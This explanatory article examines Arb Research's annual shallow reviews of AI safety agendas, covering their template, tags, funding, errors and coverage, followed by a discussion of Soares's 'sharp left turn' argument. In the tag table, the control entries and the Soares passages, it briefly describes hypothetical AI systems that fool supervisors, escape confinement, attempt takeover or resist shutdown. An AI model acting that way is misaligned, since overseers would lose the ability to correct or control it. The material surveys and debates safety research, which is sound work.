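| Target case | Not in template | Pessimistic | Average |
| Broad approach | Not in template | Behavioural | Behavioural |
| Some names | Stephen Casper, Ethan Perez and others | Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and others | Ryan Greenblatt, Nicholas Carlini and others |
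| Estimated FTEs | ? | 10–50 | 100+ |
| Outputs | 11 | 21 | 57 |
| Critiques | ? | 1 | 2 |
| Funded by | Various | Large AI companies and government evaluators | AI companies, the UK government, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and academic grants |
| Amount of money | "Large" | "Millions?" | Not in template |
| Organisational criteria | ? | Not in template | Not in template |

The summary describes what the researchers do. The entry for red-teaming did not state a theory of change until 2025. "See also" lists overlapping entries, which is useful because the boundaries between entries are loose.

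The names are people a reader could look up or contact. When a commenter in 2023 asked for several more researchers at New York University to be added, someone replied that a mention was not meant as an honour. The full-time equivalent (FTE) figure is a rough estimate of labour. Outputs are mostly papers and posts from the year under review.

The team links to objections under "critiques" without judging whether they are sound. In 2024 a commenter asked the team to remove the researcher Adam Gleave's critique of guaranteed safe AI, an agenda that seeks formal guarantees about what a system will do. The commenter thought Gleave had expressed doubt without giving reasons. The team kept the link because Gleave was contributing to the project, and recorded the complaint in a footnote. A long list of critiques is therefore not necessarily a bad sign, and a reader needs to open the links to judge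 the objections.

The fields about money changed the most. In 2023 the "resources" field was often a guess, and in 2024 the team replaced it with publicly announced funding, such as $700,050 for Timaeus and $74,000 for Simplex, a small interpretability group. They hoped to show funders how much money each agenda already had, but admitted that this was hard. In 2025 they stopped collecting the amounts and kept only the funders' names.

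### Five questions that nobody answered

The 2023 template also included five criteria that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had proposed for organisations building advanced AI. The criteria, with rough definitions, were trustworthy command (whether the leaders deserve trust), closure (whether the group can keep dangerous findings private), operational security (whether it can resist spies and thieves), commitment to the common good (whom it intends to benefit), and an alignment mindset (whether its members habitually think about how a system's goals could go wrong).

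Leech printed the criteria in the entries but put a question mark after them instead of scores. He said he wanted to remind people how little they often know about each other, not to disparage anyone. In 2024 the team removed the criteria because they had made their point and the lines were clutter. The lines had been useless for comparing groups, but without them the template had no place for a warning that an organisation doing good research might be badly run or careless with secrets.

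The 2025 edition partly filled this gap with a section on the large AI companies. A table compares five of them by the share of staff who work on safety, the leaders' stated expectations about AI, their legal obligations, and an average of safety scores from three outside sources. The averages range from 17% to 51%. The team also recorded each company's legal structure and public alignment plan, listing OpenAI's plan as "None". The scores are other people's judgments, but they give readers more information than a question mark did. Smaller organisations are still not covered in a comparable way.

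### What the tags show

Since 2024 the team has tagged most agendas in two ways. One set of tags comes from a 2023 list of 13 core safety problems by David Dalrymple (davidad). The team guesses which of these problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded. The other set comes from Richard Ngo's three-by-three grid, which sorts agendas by target case and broad approach.

Ngo's approaches are engineering (repeatedly adjusting a system's outputs), behavioural research (studying how outputs depend on inputs), and cognitive research (studying the algorithms inside). The reviewers added mathematics and philosophy, which supply concepts for the others. In 2025, for example, they tagged unlearning as cognitive and engineering work for the pessimistic case. They tagged control, the attempt to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it, as engineering and behavioural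 work for the worst case.

*Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review website, gives the number of agendas for each of Dalrymple's problems. Several of these problems concern "pivotal processes", actions drastic enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Problem | Agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
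| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Very different goals all give an AI reasons to preserve itself and gain resources | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| An AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction or shutdown (corrigibility) | 6 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair and sane | 4 |
| Humans cannot bargain over values with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
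| Humanlike minds and goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous abilities | 1 |
| Pivotal processes probably require plans too complex for people to understand | 0 |

An agenda can have several tags, and there are 128 tags in total. The three most common problems account for 79 of them, or 62%. This fits a field in which many people test and train existing models, since researchers can study weaker forms of wrongly generalised goals and fooled supervisors today.

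The zero at the bottom is much less informative than it looks. In 2024 the team explained that the problem about complex plans was largely outside the review's scope, as were the problems about dangerous abilities, fairness and competing developers, whose tags they considered very uncertain. People who work on treaties or regulation may spend all their time on the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe system first, but the reviewers leave out policy, so their work is not counted.

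Corrigibility is within the review's scope, so the contrast between its 6 agendas and the 24 on specifying values is harder to dismiss. But this doesn't mean that four times as many people work on values, because each agenda counts once, whether it employs two people or several hundred. The team could also change the totals by splitting one entry into three. A student looking for a neglected problem could reasonably start with corrigibility, but would then need to check each agenda's size and what its researchers produce.

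The tags also depend on who assigns them. Red-teaming's tag changed from "pessimistic" in 2024 to "average" in 2025. "Average" is Ngo's original name for what the reviewers' explanation calls the optimistic case, so the new tag is more hopeful, but the change could easily have come from a different person reading the same research. The researcher Alex Altair also corrected his own entry in 2024. He rejected the tag for bargaining with a superintelligence and said his work was for the pessimistic case, not the worst case.

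Some researchers reject Dalrymple's list. Arb Research's website calls the list noncanonical and one view of the field. In 2024, the team chose no problems from it for iterative alignment and wrote that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing". A commenter who works on collective intelligence (better ways for groups to think and decide together) agreed that two of the problems roughly described their aims, but thought the classification lost some nuance. Their work was also about futures in which very good and very bad things happen at once, which a list of disasters to prevent does not capture well.

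### Opinions in a review that does not rate

"We don't comment on quality," the team wrote in 2024, linking instead to one researcher's selection of the year's best work. This was sensible given how they worked, because a non-specialist who has spent an hour on an agenda can usually report what its researchers are trying to do, but their rating of its quality would mostly reflect first impressions.

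The editorials at the start of the lists had no such restriction. In 2023 Leech suggested, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably already had enough people. He also wrote that the field's real plan was to combine a dozen methods that work on weaker systems "and hope". In 2024 the team predicted that alignment tests with public questions would soon lose their meaning, because companies would probably train models on them. By 2025 the editorial had grown to about 6,000 words, and Leech published it separately. The list itself still contained some blunt opinions, such as the claim that Chinese AI companies "often don't attempt to be safe".

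Opinions are harder to notice when they are part of an entry. For iterative alignment, the 2023 text listed "imputed assumptions", such as that a model will find deception hard at its first attempt and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. It also gave a more charitable argument, that developers can observe some failures and correct them. In 2024 the reviewers labelled a similar list of assumptions "theory of change (imputed)" and dropped the charitable argument. In 2025 they also dropped the word "imputed", so a new reader could easily conclude that the description came from the approach's supporters rather than the reviewers.

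The team stopped using "prosaic alignment" in 2024 because they thought a label should be acceptable to the people it covers. The label "iterative alignment" meets that standard better than the list of assumptions does.

### Does a long list look like progress?

One commenter argued that the team should not publish the review, because its length fools people into thinking the field has made a lot of progress. The team disagreed but put a warning at the top of the 2024 edition. They called the list "an exercise in quantity", wrote that activity is different from progress, and told readers to consider whether the work helps.

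The review listed about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Shallow Review's *Methodology* explains the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown", and puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. If research output grew at the same rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase in 2025 probably came from the more thorough search. Someone who saw only the totals might think that safety research had more than doubled in a year.

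A warning at the top does not fully solve this problem, because the authors expect people to search the text rather than read it. Leech called the 2023 edition "unreadably long" and recommended using the browser's search. A reader who goes straight to red-teaming in the 2025 edition finds 57 outputs, with no indication of which ones changed anyone's mind or made a system safer.

The list is still worth keeping, because without it a newcomer would find it much harder to learn that an agenda exists, what people have tried and who objects to it. The team could better answer the commenter by marking a few outputs in each entry as the most important, but it would then have to judge their quality, which it has decided not to do.

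### Checks before and after publication

Leech and his collaborator talked to a couple of dozen researchers in 2023 to check their summaries. For the 2024 edition, the team hoped that more than half of the people covered would approve their entries. Leech didn't give the approval rate in the final report, but mentioned that only Altair's entry needed notable edits after publication.

In 2025 the team asked ten friends in AI safety to review a draft of about 80 pages, and then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best. For most of the agendas that seemed to have produced nothing that year, the team asked the people involved whether it had missed any work. Some of the people asked may not have replied, but the acknowledgements name 34 people who helped.

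All three editions invited corrections in the comments, and some of these changed what the review covered. In 2023 a commenter pointed out that the review had left out the agenda of surrounding an untrusted model with filters, monitors and other AI systems that would catch it if it tried to take over. The authors added an entry. Other commenters said the wider area was best known as AI control, and the 2025 edition had an entry on control with 22 outputs. In 2024 a researcher who studies how human social instincts might inform AI design pointed out that his agenda had disappeared from the list, and the team restored it.

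The people whose work an entry describes are usually best placed to correct it because they know the headcounts and the papers, but they also have an interest in how the entry presents them. Another commenter in 2023 expected a similar problem to make the list less clear over time, because once people relied on it, others would try to influence its contents.

### Who pays for the reviews

Leech wrote the 2023 edition without funding and failed to get any afterwards. He recommended the funder Lightspeed Grants to readers and disclosed that it had given Arb Research an open-ended grant.

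Leech's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* sought funding for the next edition on Manifund, where donors publicly fund projects. For $8,000, the team would spend 80 hours on a basic update and rely on commenters to find mistakes. For $13,000, they would check details much more carefully and write more analysis. For $17,000, they would add a section on academic work and a polished report for policymakers.

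Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whose work appears in the reviews, was one of the donors. He helped fund the basic version, which he expected to be less accurate than the expensive ones, though he thought commenters would find most of the errors. He valued such collections mainly as lists of areas and links for newcomers, and was less interested in opinions about which areas matter most unless the author had excellent taste.

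The project had raised about $10,000 when Open Philanthropy noticed it. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a grant of $5,000, and a private donor offered to cover the difference. After comments from funders, the team dropped the polished report, spent the money on salaries and kept the surplus for 2025. Another donor sent $10,000 towards the 2025 edition, which Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, also funded.

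Open Philanthropy funds a large share of the research on the list. In 2024 the team named it as a funder of evaluations, interpretability and many smaller projects, and one of the red-teaming outputs in 2025 is Open Philanthropy's description of the research it wanted to fund. This could make reviewers reluctant to criticise Open Philanthropy or its grantees. But the 2024 grant was small, and the reviews contain no ratings that could be inflated. Any influence would more likely affect which topics get their own entry and which critiques the team links to. There is no evidence that this happened, but a reader who wants to know whether Open Philanthropy funds the right things would need other sources too.

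### The next edition

Leech found that the field's active agendas had changed completely in the five years before the 2023 review, and ended its introduction with "See you in 5 years". The next edition came out 13 months later, on 29 December 2024, and the third in mid-December 2025.

No 2026 edition appears to have come out by 5 December 2026, but one seems to be in preparation. In an undated comment on Manifund, Leech said he was fully funding a project that, from his description, is the next review. He mentioned experiments "last year" with an AI-made taxonomy, which matches the 2025 edition. Leech wrote that neither he nor Arb Research would take any of the money, and that the people who had done most of the work on earlier editions would do it again. His reasons for a new edition included a return of theoretical work and new research on "legal alignment".

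Readers have suggested a continuously updated version since the beginning. In 2023 they proposed a wiki, or a shared document in which researchers would maintain their own entries. In 2024 someone suggested a public code repository where anyone could submit changes. The team published its data and code in such a repository in 2025 and added a searchable website, but both cover a single year. In reply to a comment on that edition, the team said it was thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual".

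Leech acknowledged in the Manifund comment that AI tools have made a rough version of such a list easy to produce. He still expected the team to have to rethink the categories by hand, because the AI-made ones had been "extremely lacklustre", though he thought the tools were worth testing again. He welcomed other maps of the field but did not consider them replacements for the review.

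## How reliable are the shallow reviews as a record?

Leech and colleagues guessed that more than ten inaccurate claims remained in the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, and added that nobody, themselves included, had read all of the material. Comparing the three editions published so far with each other and with the corrections in the comments shows that the reviews are fairly good evidence that a line of work exists but poor evidence that one has ended. Their staffing figures are too rough to show how fast an area is growing.

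### Agendas declared dead or silent

*Appendices to the live agendas* listed 17 entries in its 2023 graveyard. It named a successor or added some other qualification for 11 of them, so those entries didn't claim that the work had simply stopped. Two more had only a question mark. The remaining four plainly declared an idea dead: logical inductors (the subject of the MIRI paper that Larks admired), quantilizers, automated semantic interpretability, and market-making, a proposal by the researcher Evan Hubinger that is related to debate.

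The table compares these four claims, and three other cases, with the 2025 list. The last column is a judgment based on the entries.

| Agenda | Earlier listing | Closest entry in 2025 | Outputs in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Graveyard in 2023, as renamed | Debate | 6 | A renaming, since undone |
| Quantilizers | Graveyard in 2023 | Mild optimisation | 4 | Method apparently inactive, aim still alive |
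| Automated semantic interpretability | Graveyard in 2023 | AI explanations of AIs | 5 | Wrong call |
| Logical inductors, market-making | Graveyard in 2023 | None | None | No sign of a mistake |
| Manual reverse engineering of models | Possibly fading in 2023 | Reverse engineering | 33 | Wrong call, soon corrected |
| Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight | No public output in 2024 | Chain-of-thought monitoring | 17 | Revival across several companies |

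Research on debate was still active in 2023. The main list that year described work at Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0", and the outputs of that work included the paper *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The graveyard entry was really a claim that the word "debate" had fallen out of use, and this was wrong too, since researchers kept using it.

A quantilizer is an AI system that picks at random from, say, the best 10% of the actions a person might take. It avoids always taking the single best-scoring action because that one is the most likely to exploit a flaw in the scoring. Quantilizers are one approach to mild optimisation, the broader aim of building systems that settle for good enough. Mild optimisation has had a live entry in every edition, but none of its four outputs in 2025 mentions quantilizers in its title. Putting quantilizers in the graveyard may therefore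 have been right, but a reader who took that as a verdict on mild optimisation would have been misled.

The entry on automated semantic interpretability is the clearest mistake, and it was probably already wrong when it was published. The authors meant software that proposes explanations of what a model's parts represent, instead of only checking explanations that people suggest. The same edition listed "Larger models reading smaller models" under mechanistic interpretability, apparently referring to OpenAI's experiment in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. A year later the list included Transluce, which has about six people and builds such tools, and by 2025 the estimate for the agenda was 15–30.

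The 2023 shallow review originally expressed doubt that anyone was still putting much effort into manual reverse engineering. A researcher who had just trained under Neel Nanda replied that three of the four outputs from Nanda's latest group of trainees were exactly this type of work, and the entry was changed to "alive and well".

Externalised reasoning oversight means getting a model to write out its actual reasoning and supervising it by reading what it writes. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed Anthropic's work on this among the agendas without public outputs that year. The only active agenda devoted to keeping written reasoning true to the model's actual reasoning was a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, with an estimated staff of one. But OpenAI had just released o1, a model trained to reason at length in text before it answers, and other companies soon built similar systems.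 By 2025 Arb Research listed 17 outputs on monitoring such reasoning (although two of them are a paper and its announcement) and estimated that 10 to 100 people were working on it. The 2024 listing was probably accurate about one team at one company, but a student who took it as a sign that the idea was exhausted would have been mistaken.

The kinds of entries in the graveyard changed from year to year, so the fall from 17 entries to two in 2025 doesn't mean that agendas have stopped becoming inactive. The graveyard listed mostly ideas in 2023 and mostly groups in 2024, such as FHI and MIRI's agent foundations team.

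Many agendas also disappear from the reviews without being listed in the graveyard. The 2023 review pointed readers from HCH, an abandoned idea, to QACI, a related one that was still active. QACI is a plan to have an AI work out its own goal from a mathematical definition. It had an entry in 2024 but none in 2025, and the team didn't list it as silent or inactive either. Two small agendas from 2023, on performative prediction and concept extrapolation, disappeared the same way in 2024. A reader can't tell whether such work ended or the team merged it into another entry or forgot it. The team did forget one agenda in 2024, on human social instincts, and later restored it.

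The reviews can also be unclear about what has ended. The 2024 review listed only "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team as dead. The team had aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research. A commenter objected that, according to press reports, OpenAI had dissolved the whole team and its leaders had left. One of the reviewers answered that other people were continuing the agenda, and the commenter agreed. Both were right, but a reader who wanted to know whether OpenAI was still pursuing its plan needed the commenter's version. The 2025 entry for OpenAI notes that Superalignment has no named successor.

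### What the staffing estimates can show

The table gives the estimated number of full-time equivalents for six agendas. The question marks are the reviewers' own.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | About 1,000 | 1,000+ | More than 500 |
| Capability evaluations | About 63 | 100+ | 100+ |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Control | 10? | 9 | 5–50 |
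| Mild optimisation | 2? | ? | 10–50 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |

There is no reason to believe that iterative alignment lost half its people, although the estimates seem to show this. "More than 500" is compatible with 1,000, and Arb Research added the words "in some sense". It is also unclear who counts as part of the group. In 2023 the examples included Scale, which supplies training data, and Hugging Face, which hosts models, while the 2025 estimate refers to the post-training teams at most laboratories, which train models further after their initial training.

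The shallow reviews don't show whether work on evaluations grew a lot or hardly at all between 2024 and 2025. The apparent lack of growth is mainly due to the team splitting the area up. In 2025 there were ten further entries for particular kinds of evaluation, not counting red-teaming, with estimates such as 30–80 people for deception and 30–60 for scheming. The lowest estimates for all eleven entries add up to 261, which would suggest that the workforce had more than doubled in a year. But that total counts some people several times, because they are named in more than one entry. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, for example, is named in three.

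The interpretability figures are also hard to compare, because they cover a different category each year. The 2023 figure of 80 was for people trying to reconstruct a model's algorithms in full. The 2024 figure was for a catch-all entry that, the team warned, overlapped heavily with neighbouring entries. The 2025 figure of 100–200 was for reverse engineering, with another 50–100 people listed under sparse autoencoders and related tools. Growth of 20% a year, the rate the team gives for the whole field, would have raised the 2023 figure to about 115 by 2025. That fits the 2025 range, but so does total growth of anywhere from 25% to 150%.

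Some of the estimates themselves look wrong. Two of the 2025 entries, "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability", list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 people, probably because someone split one entry in two and copied the fields. The 2025 estimate for control starts at five, although the 2024 estimate was nine for essentially one organisation, Redwood Research, and the 2025 entry also names three large AI companies and a British government institute. Mild optimisation is estimated to have at least ten people, but Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote three of its four outputs. The fourth comes from Google DeepMind, and the estimate may include everyone who worked on it.

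The figures are most useful for very small agendas, because someone can count the people. The learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned, has had two or three people in every edition. Counting is much harder inside a company. In 2024 the reviewers gave a figure of 80 for OpenAI's safety systems staff, but warned that it included many people who worked on blocking bad language and copyright violations, so the number of safety researchers depends on whether those jobs count.

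### Known errors and who found them

The simplest errors concern headcounts and funding. The figure of two for Kosoy's agenda in 2023 is a correction of the original three to six. Someone from the project wrote that it had about two full-time employees and one other major contributor, and that two of its funders were missing from the entry. Leech and colleagues fixed both points. They had also named MIRI as the funder of another project, but its researcher explained that he had reduced his hours at MIRI to do the work and that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for it months later. He also thought the project belonged under a different heading, and Leech and colleagues moved it.

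A researcher was surprised to see a figure of $68,000 next to his project, because Lightspeed Grants had turned him down. The number came from a list of recommendations that another funder, whose software Lightspeed used, had apparently published too early. The entry was wrong when he read it, but about a week later Lightspeed told him that he would get a grant after all, because the donor Jaan Tallinn had increased its budget.

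Omissions are harder to fix than wrong numbers, because adding an agenda takes more work. Leech and colleagues quickly added missing names in 2023, but didn't add several missing projects until the next edition. One commenter mentioned SatisfIA, a project in Potsdam on mild optimisation, and its leader Jobst Heitzig appeared in the 2024 entry. Another mentioned self-other overlap, a method meant to reduce deception by making a model represent itself and others in similar ways, and it was also listed a year later. Yoshua Bengio's new research, which Leech and colleagues called a big omission in 2023, had its own entry by 2025, under "Scientist AI".

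At least one correction was incomplete. The researcher who had objected to the description of his work in *Appendices to the live agendas*, evidently Steven Byrnes, got the proper entry the author had promised him, but in about May 2024 the combined text of the 2023 edition still listed his name beside the description he had rejected, which was about getting alignment data from brain recordings. Nobody seems to have checked whether the promise covered both places.

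The reviewers sometimes misread a source. In 2023 they listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for formally checking an AI's actions against a model of the world. A reader pointed out that Soares had described himself as "simply attempting to regurgitate the idea". The reviewers repeated the mistake in 2024, under guaranteed safe AI, and the same reader corrected them again. The link was gone by 2025. Readers also found smaller faults in the 2024 edition, including a duplicate row in its spreadsheet and a critique of QACI that its author had deleted.

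The worst known error is in the 2025 edition's entry for AE Studio, a design consultancy that funds its own alignment research. The entry originally listed three outputs under made-up titles, although the links led to real work by the company. It also listed an invented critique, *The "Alignment Bonus" is a Dangerous Mirage*, whose web address contained "example-critique", a placeholder that a language model had evidently written. Someone from AE Studio pointed out the errors in a comment, supplied the correct titles, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The team corrected the titles and left the field for critiques empty.

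At least one other entry, "Synthetic data for alignment", has a similar error. The reviewers credit a paper on inoculation prompting to Said Boulite and colleagues, and one on unsupervised elicitation to Haotian Jiang and colleagues. Elsewhere in the same edition, they credit the first to Nevan Wichers and colleagues and the second to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. Wichers and Wen are also among the names at the top of the synthetic data entry, so the mistake is almost certainly in that entry's list of outputs. The papers are real and the links lead to the right authors, but the text is unsafe to cite.

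Duplicates inflate some of the totals too. The lists of 57 outputs for red-teaming and 34 for capability evaluations each include two items twice. This makes little practical difference, but it suggests that nobody read the longest lists in full before publication.

Most of these corrections came from people who knew the work personally. AE Studio's researchers caught the invented titles because they follow LessWrong closely. The authors listed in the synthetic data entry may not know the entry exists. The corrected entries are therefore likely more accurate than the rest, and the least reliable ones are probably about academics who never visit the forum.

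### Work the reviews tend to miss

The reviews' coverage is also uneven. One commenter thought the 2023 list favoured projects familiar to LessWrong readers. Leech replied that the site had been biased against work on institutions and social context until the year before, but no longer was, and that he had left most such work out to keep the list manageable. The commenter also rejected Leech's dismissal of most of the projects funded by the US National Science Foundation, arguing that Open Philanthropy's staff had helped choose them and were unlikely to have picked many that had nothing to do with advanced AI.

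The later editions don't settle that argument. The 2024 list had an entry for the programme, with $18 million granted that year. In the 2025 edition, the programme appears only as an abbreviation in the cross-references under guaranteed safe AI. Its researchers may have published work that the team filed elsewhere, but someone looking for the programme would probably conclude that it had ended.

Searching research archives helps with the forum bias, but it introduces a bias towards work that uses the field's own vocabulary. The general search for the 2025 edition relied on terms such as "AI alignment". One commenter in 2023 thought that most of the alignment work that would eventually matter was being done in fields such as differential geometry and control theory, and that people would only recognise the connection later. Nobody can test that yet, but if it is true, searching for such terms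 is a poor way to find the work.

The reviewers try to include early and hard-to-explain ideas, but Arb Research admits that "in general we fail", and that it mostly captures problems on which people can already write papers. In 2024 the team said it left out exploratory research without a manifesto. All three editions also omit private work. In 2023 the entry for the Alignment Research Center's theory team had nothing public to list, and Apollo Research had an interpretability agenda it had not published. The number of outputs listed for a group is therefore a bad guide to how much work it does if the group is secretive or its problem is hard.

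The reviews record critiques even less completely than outputs. In the 2024 edition, the team reported finding no critiques for at least 20 entries. For the research group FOCAL, which studies how AI systems should cooperate, the only critique listed came from the group itself, which said its theory of change was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". The 2025 team looked for critiques through LessWrong links, academic citations and manual searches, but still described its coverage as probably severely lacking. It mostly left out criticism posted on social networks.

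An empty critiques field often means that few people have examined the agenda, though it can look like approval. Iterative alignment has one of the longest lists of critiques partly because most of the industry uses it, while a two-person theory project can go for years without anyone writing a critique. Byrnes's agenda had no known critique in 2024 and one in 2025, which reflects the search, or who had time to write, more than any change in his research.

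### Shallow or deep?

Readers liked the 2023 edition. The LessWrong team promoted it to the site's curated posts, and the moderator who did so liked most of its opinions and wanted something similar every few months. It placed 46th in the site's annual review. One user who assessed it called it solid and comprehensive and said they returned to it to remind themselves who was working on what. These readers praised it as a useful reference, but none claimed to have checked the entries.

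One commenter on the 2023 edition wanted a different kind of review, an openly opinionated survey that would explain every agenda in terms of a single view of the alignment problem, including the assumptions each agenda depends on. They conceded that this would require a deep understanding of all the agendas, that some would get far more space than others, and that no such survey could speak for the whole field. But they thought the field already had plenty of different perspectives and lacked convergence between them, and that people often couldn't tell whether they disagreed or were using different words for the same thing.

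Another commenter strongly agreed and said they would have considered writing such a survey themselves if the shallow review had not existed. An index that covers everything may make a more demanding project seem unnecessary, and correcting the index would not fix that. Someone replied that deep and shallow reviews have such different purposes that one should not discourage the other.

The reply seems right about the purposes. A newcomer can learn from the shallow reviews that both debate and control exist and whom to ask about them, but not which facts would make a supporter of one switch to the other. One commenter needed 100 hours to explain a single disagreement, so a deep survey of 70 agendas is unrealistic, but in a few months one person could carefully compare five or six that compete for the same researchers. The comparison would also reveal errors that researchers rarely report in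 descriptions of their own work, such as a flattering but inaccurate account of what their method assumes.

### Were the editorial opinions right?

Leech's opinions at the start of the 2023 list are easier to judge than most of the entries, because some of them were about where the field was going.

People kept joining mechanistic interpretability after Leech suggested that it probably had enough people. In 2025, sparse autoencoders and related tools had 44 listed outputs, more than any other agenda except red-teaming. That year Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results with sparse autoencoders and made research on them a lower priority. This supports the view that too many people were working on sparse autoencoders, but it supports Leech's broader claim less strongly, because the team moved to other kinds of interpretability instead of leaving the area.

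His claim that the large laboratories were staking everything on scalable oversight looks exaggerated. It fitted OpenAI, which had promised 20% of its secured computing power to the Superalignment project. But in the same edition he placed the Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams under a heading for groups "making lots of bets rather than following one agenda". By 2025 OpenAI's project no longer existed, and Anthropic had separate teams for interpretability, control and model character, among others.

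The less flattering description of the field's actual plan, as a pile of partial methods and some hope, has held up better. In 2025 Arb Research estimated that more than 100 people were building safeguards such as filters and monitors around models, and summarised the theory behind this work as putting many hardened layers on top of a model that may itself be unsafe. It is still unknown whether these methods will be enough for much more capable systems.

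After finding that the live agendas had changed completely in five years, Leech also suspected that a couple of those on his list would still be around in 2028. Kosoy's and Byrnes's agendas were still live in the 2025 edition, as were John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions and the study of how structure develops during training. The prediction would fail only if at least three of these four ended by 2028, so it looks safe, and turnover in the field now looks slower than he thought.

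## Why do some reviewers conclude that most agendas fail?

In 2022, several well-known researchers said that most of the field was working on the wrong problem. They thought most agendas would leave the most dangerous problem unsolved even if the researchers pursuing them achieved everything they hoped for. This concerned them more than careless experiments or bad papers.

Soares described alignment as "normally hard" rather than impossible, and thought that very little effort was going into it. His verdicts on other people's plans therefore depend heavily on what he thinks the problem is.

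### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team will eventually train an AI system whose abilities extend far beyond its training tasks, much as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets. The system would understand physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. But its good behaviour would turn out to be shallow and would not carry over to new situations.

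Soares expects this asymmetry because a system can learn the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making effective plans from many different tasks. These lessons push it towards general competence. But a competent system can have almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes it towards the one its developers intended. Competence also works against some of their safeguards, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

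His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, and this produced appetites for food and sex. When the apes' descendants became clever enough to understand genes, they still pursued food and sex for their own sake rather than to spread their genes, and they invented contraception.

Soares imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its systems to let certain characters remove them from video games, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then a system's abilities increase sharply, it works out why it should avoid shutdown, and the training that made it accept removal from a game stops working.

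Soares's sharp left turn hypothesis is difficult to test in advance because he expects today's systems to behave well whether or not such a turn is coming. He admitted that this was inconvenient, and that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he could not specify those levels beforehand.

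In the discussion under Soares's essay on the various plans, the researcher Quintin Pope objected to the evolutionary evidence. He argued that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, through the brain's reward system and way of learning, and that each person then acquired values from experience. Pope thought training an AI was more like a person's upbringing than the evolution of a species. He gave about 66% of the weight to evidence from human learning and 4% to evidence from evolution when judging how training shapes an AI's goals. He added that someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out after gaining enormous power. Another commenter replied that most people live in conditions much like those they grew up in, so their stable values are weak evidence about what happens after a drastic change.

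Both comparisons are weakest when applied to a large leap in ability, which is the crucial case. Researchers can study billions of upbringings, but none produced a mind as far beyond other people as people are beyond apes. Evolution did produce such a leap, but only once, and AI developers, unlike evolution, can foresee results and adjust their methods.

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, suggested animal breeding as a better comparison, because breeders choose what to select for. He thought if someone had carefully bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, they would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human ability. He allowed that the method might still break down, but plausibly only far beyond that range.

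Others reverse Soares's claim and argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, includes this argument. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. Its author ended up mostly pessimistic.

### Four plans and the researchers' replies

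Soares reviewed about a dozen plans, asking whether each would help with a sharp left turn. He wrote most of his verdicts as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers and warned that he was probably misunderstanding them. He showed only a few of the dialogues to the real researchers, because waiting for comments had already delayed publication.

He counted about three approaches that addressed part of the hard problem, all supported by his own institute, MIRI. He thought one more might help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations, and two could add a little safety if other research solved the main problem. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He explained that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, almost everyone whose work he saw as addressing the problem. That accounts for the overlap, but the overlap is still a reason to want a second opinion from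 someone with a different idea of what the hard part is.

Truthful AI, one of the nine, aims for AI systems that do not make false statements. In Soares's version, developers could simply ask such a system whether it was plotting against them. He replied that nobody knows how to keep a system directed at any chosen goal through a sharp left turn. Even building one that reliably made as much diamond as possible would be an enormous advance, and truth is much harder to define than diamond, which is only carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Developers would have to decide, for example, which ways of translating an AI's unfamiliar concepts into human ones count as manipulation. Assuming a truthful system therefore means assuming that developers can already keep a system directed at a chosen goal through a sharp left turn.

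The researchers mostly agreed, and denied that they had ever claimed otherwise. The truthful AI paper has an appendix on alignment, whose main author wrote that training for truthfulness was not in itself a plan for any central alignment problem. A co-author of the paper, apparently Owen Cotton-Barratt, commented on the EA Forum copy of Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He hoped that institutions for truthful AI would leave society better prepared for harder problems, and that the topic would attract talented people who would not otherwise work on anything related to alignment. He accepted that Soares could criticise him for not working on the hard part, but rejected "the charge of missing the point". He did not yet see the hard part clearly, and feared that starting on it too early would lead to work he later considered irrelevant.

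Soares was right that truthful AI would not solve his problem, but he presented it as a failed attempt to do so. Someone deciding whether to fund it would need to judge the benefits its authors intended, which his verdict does not cover.

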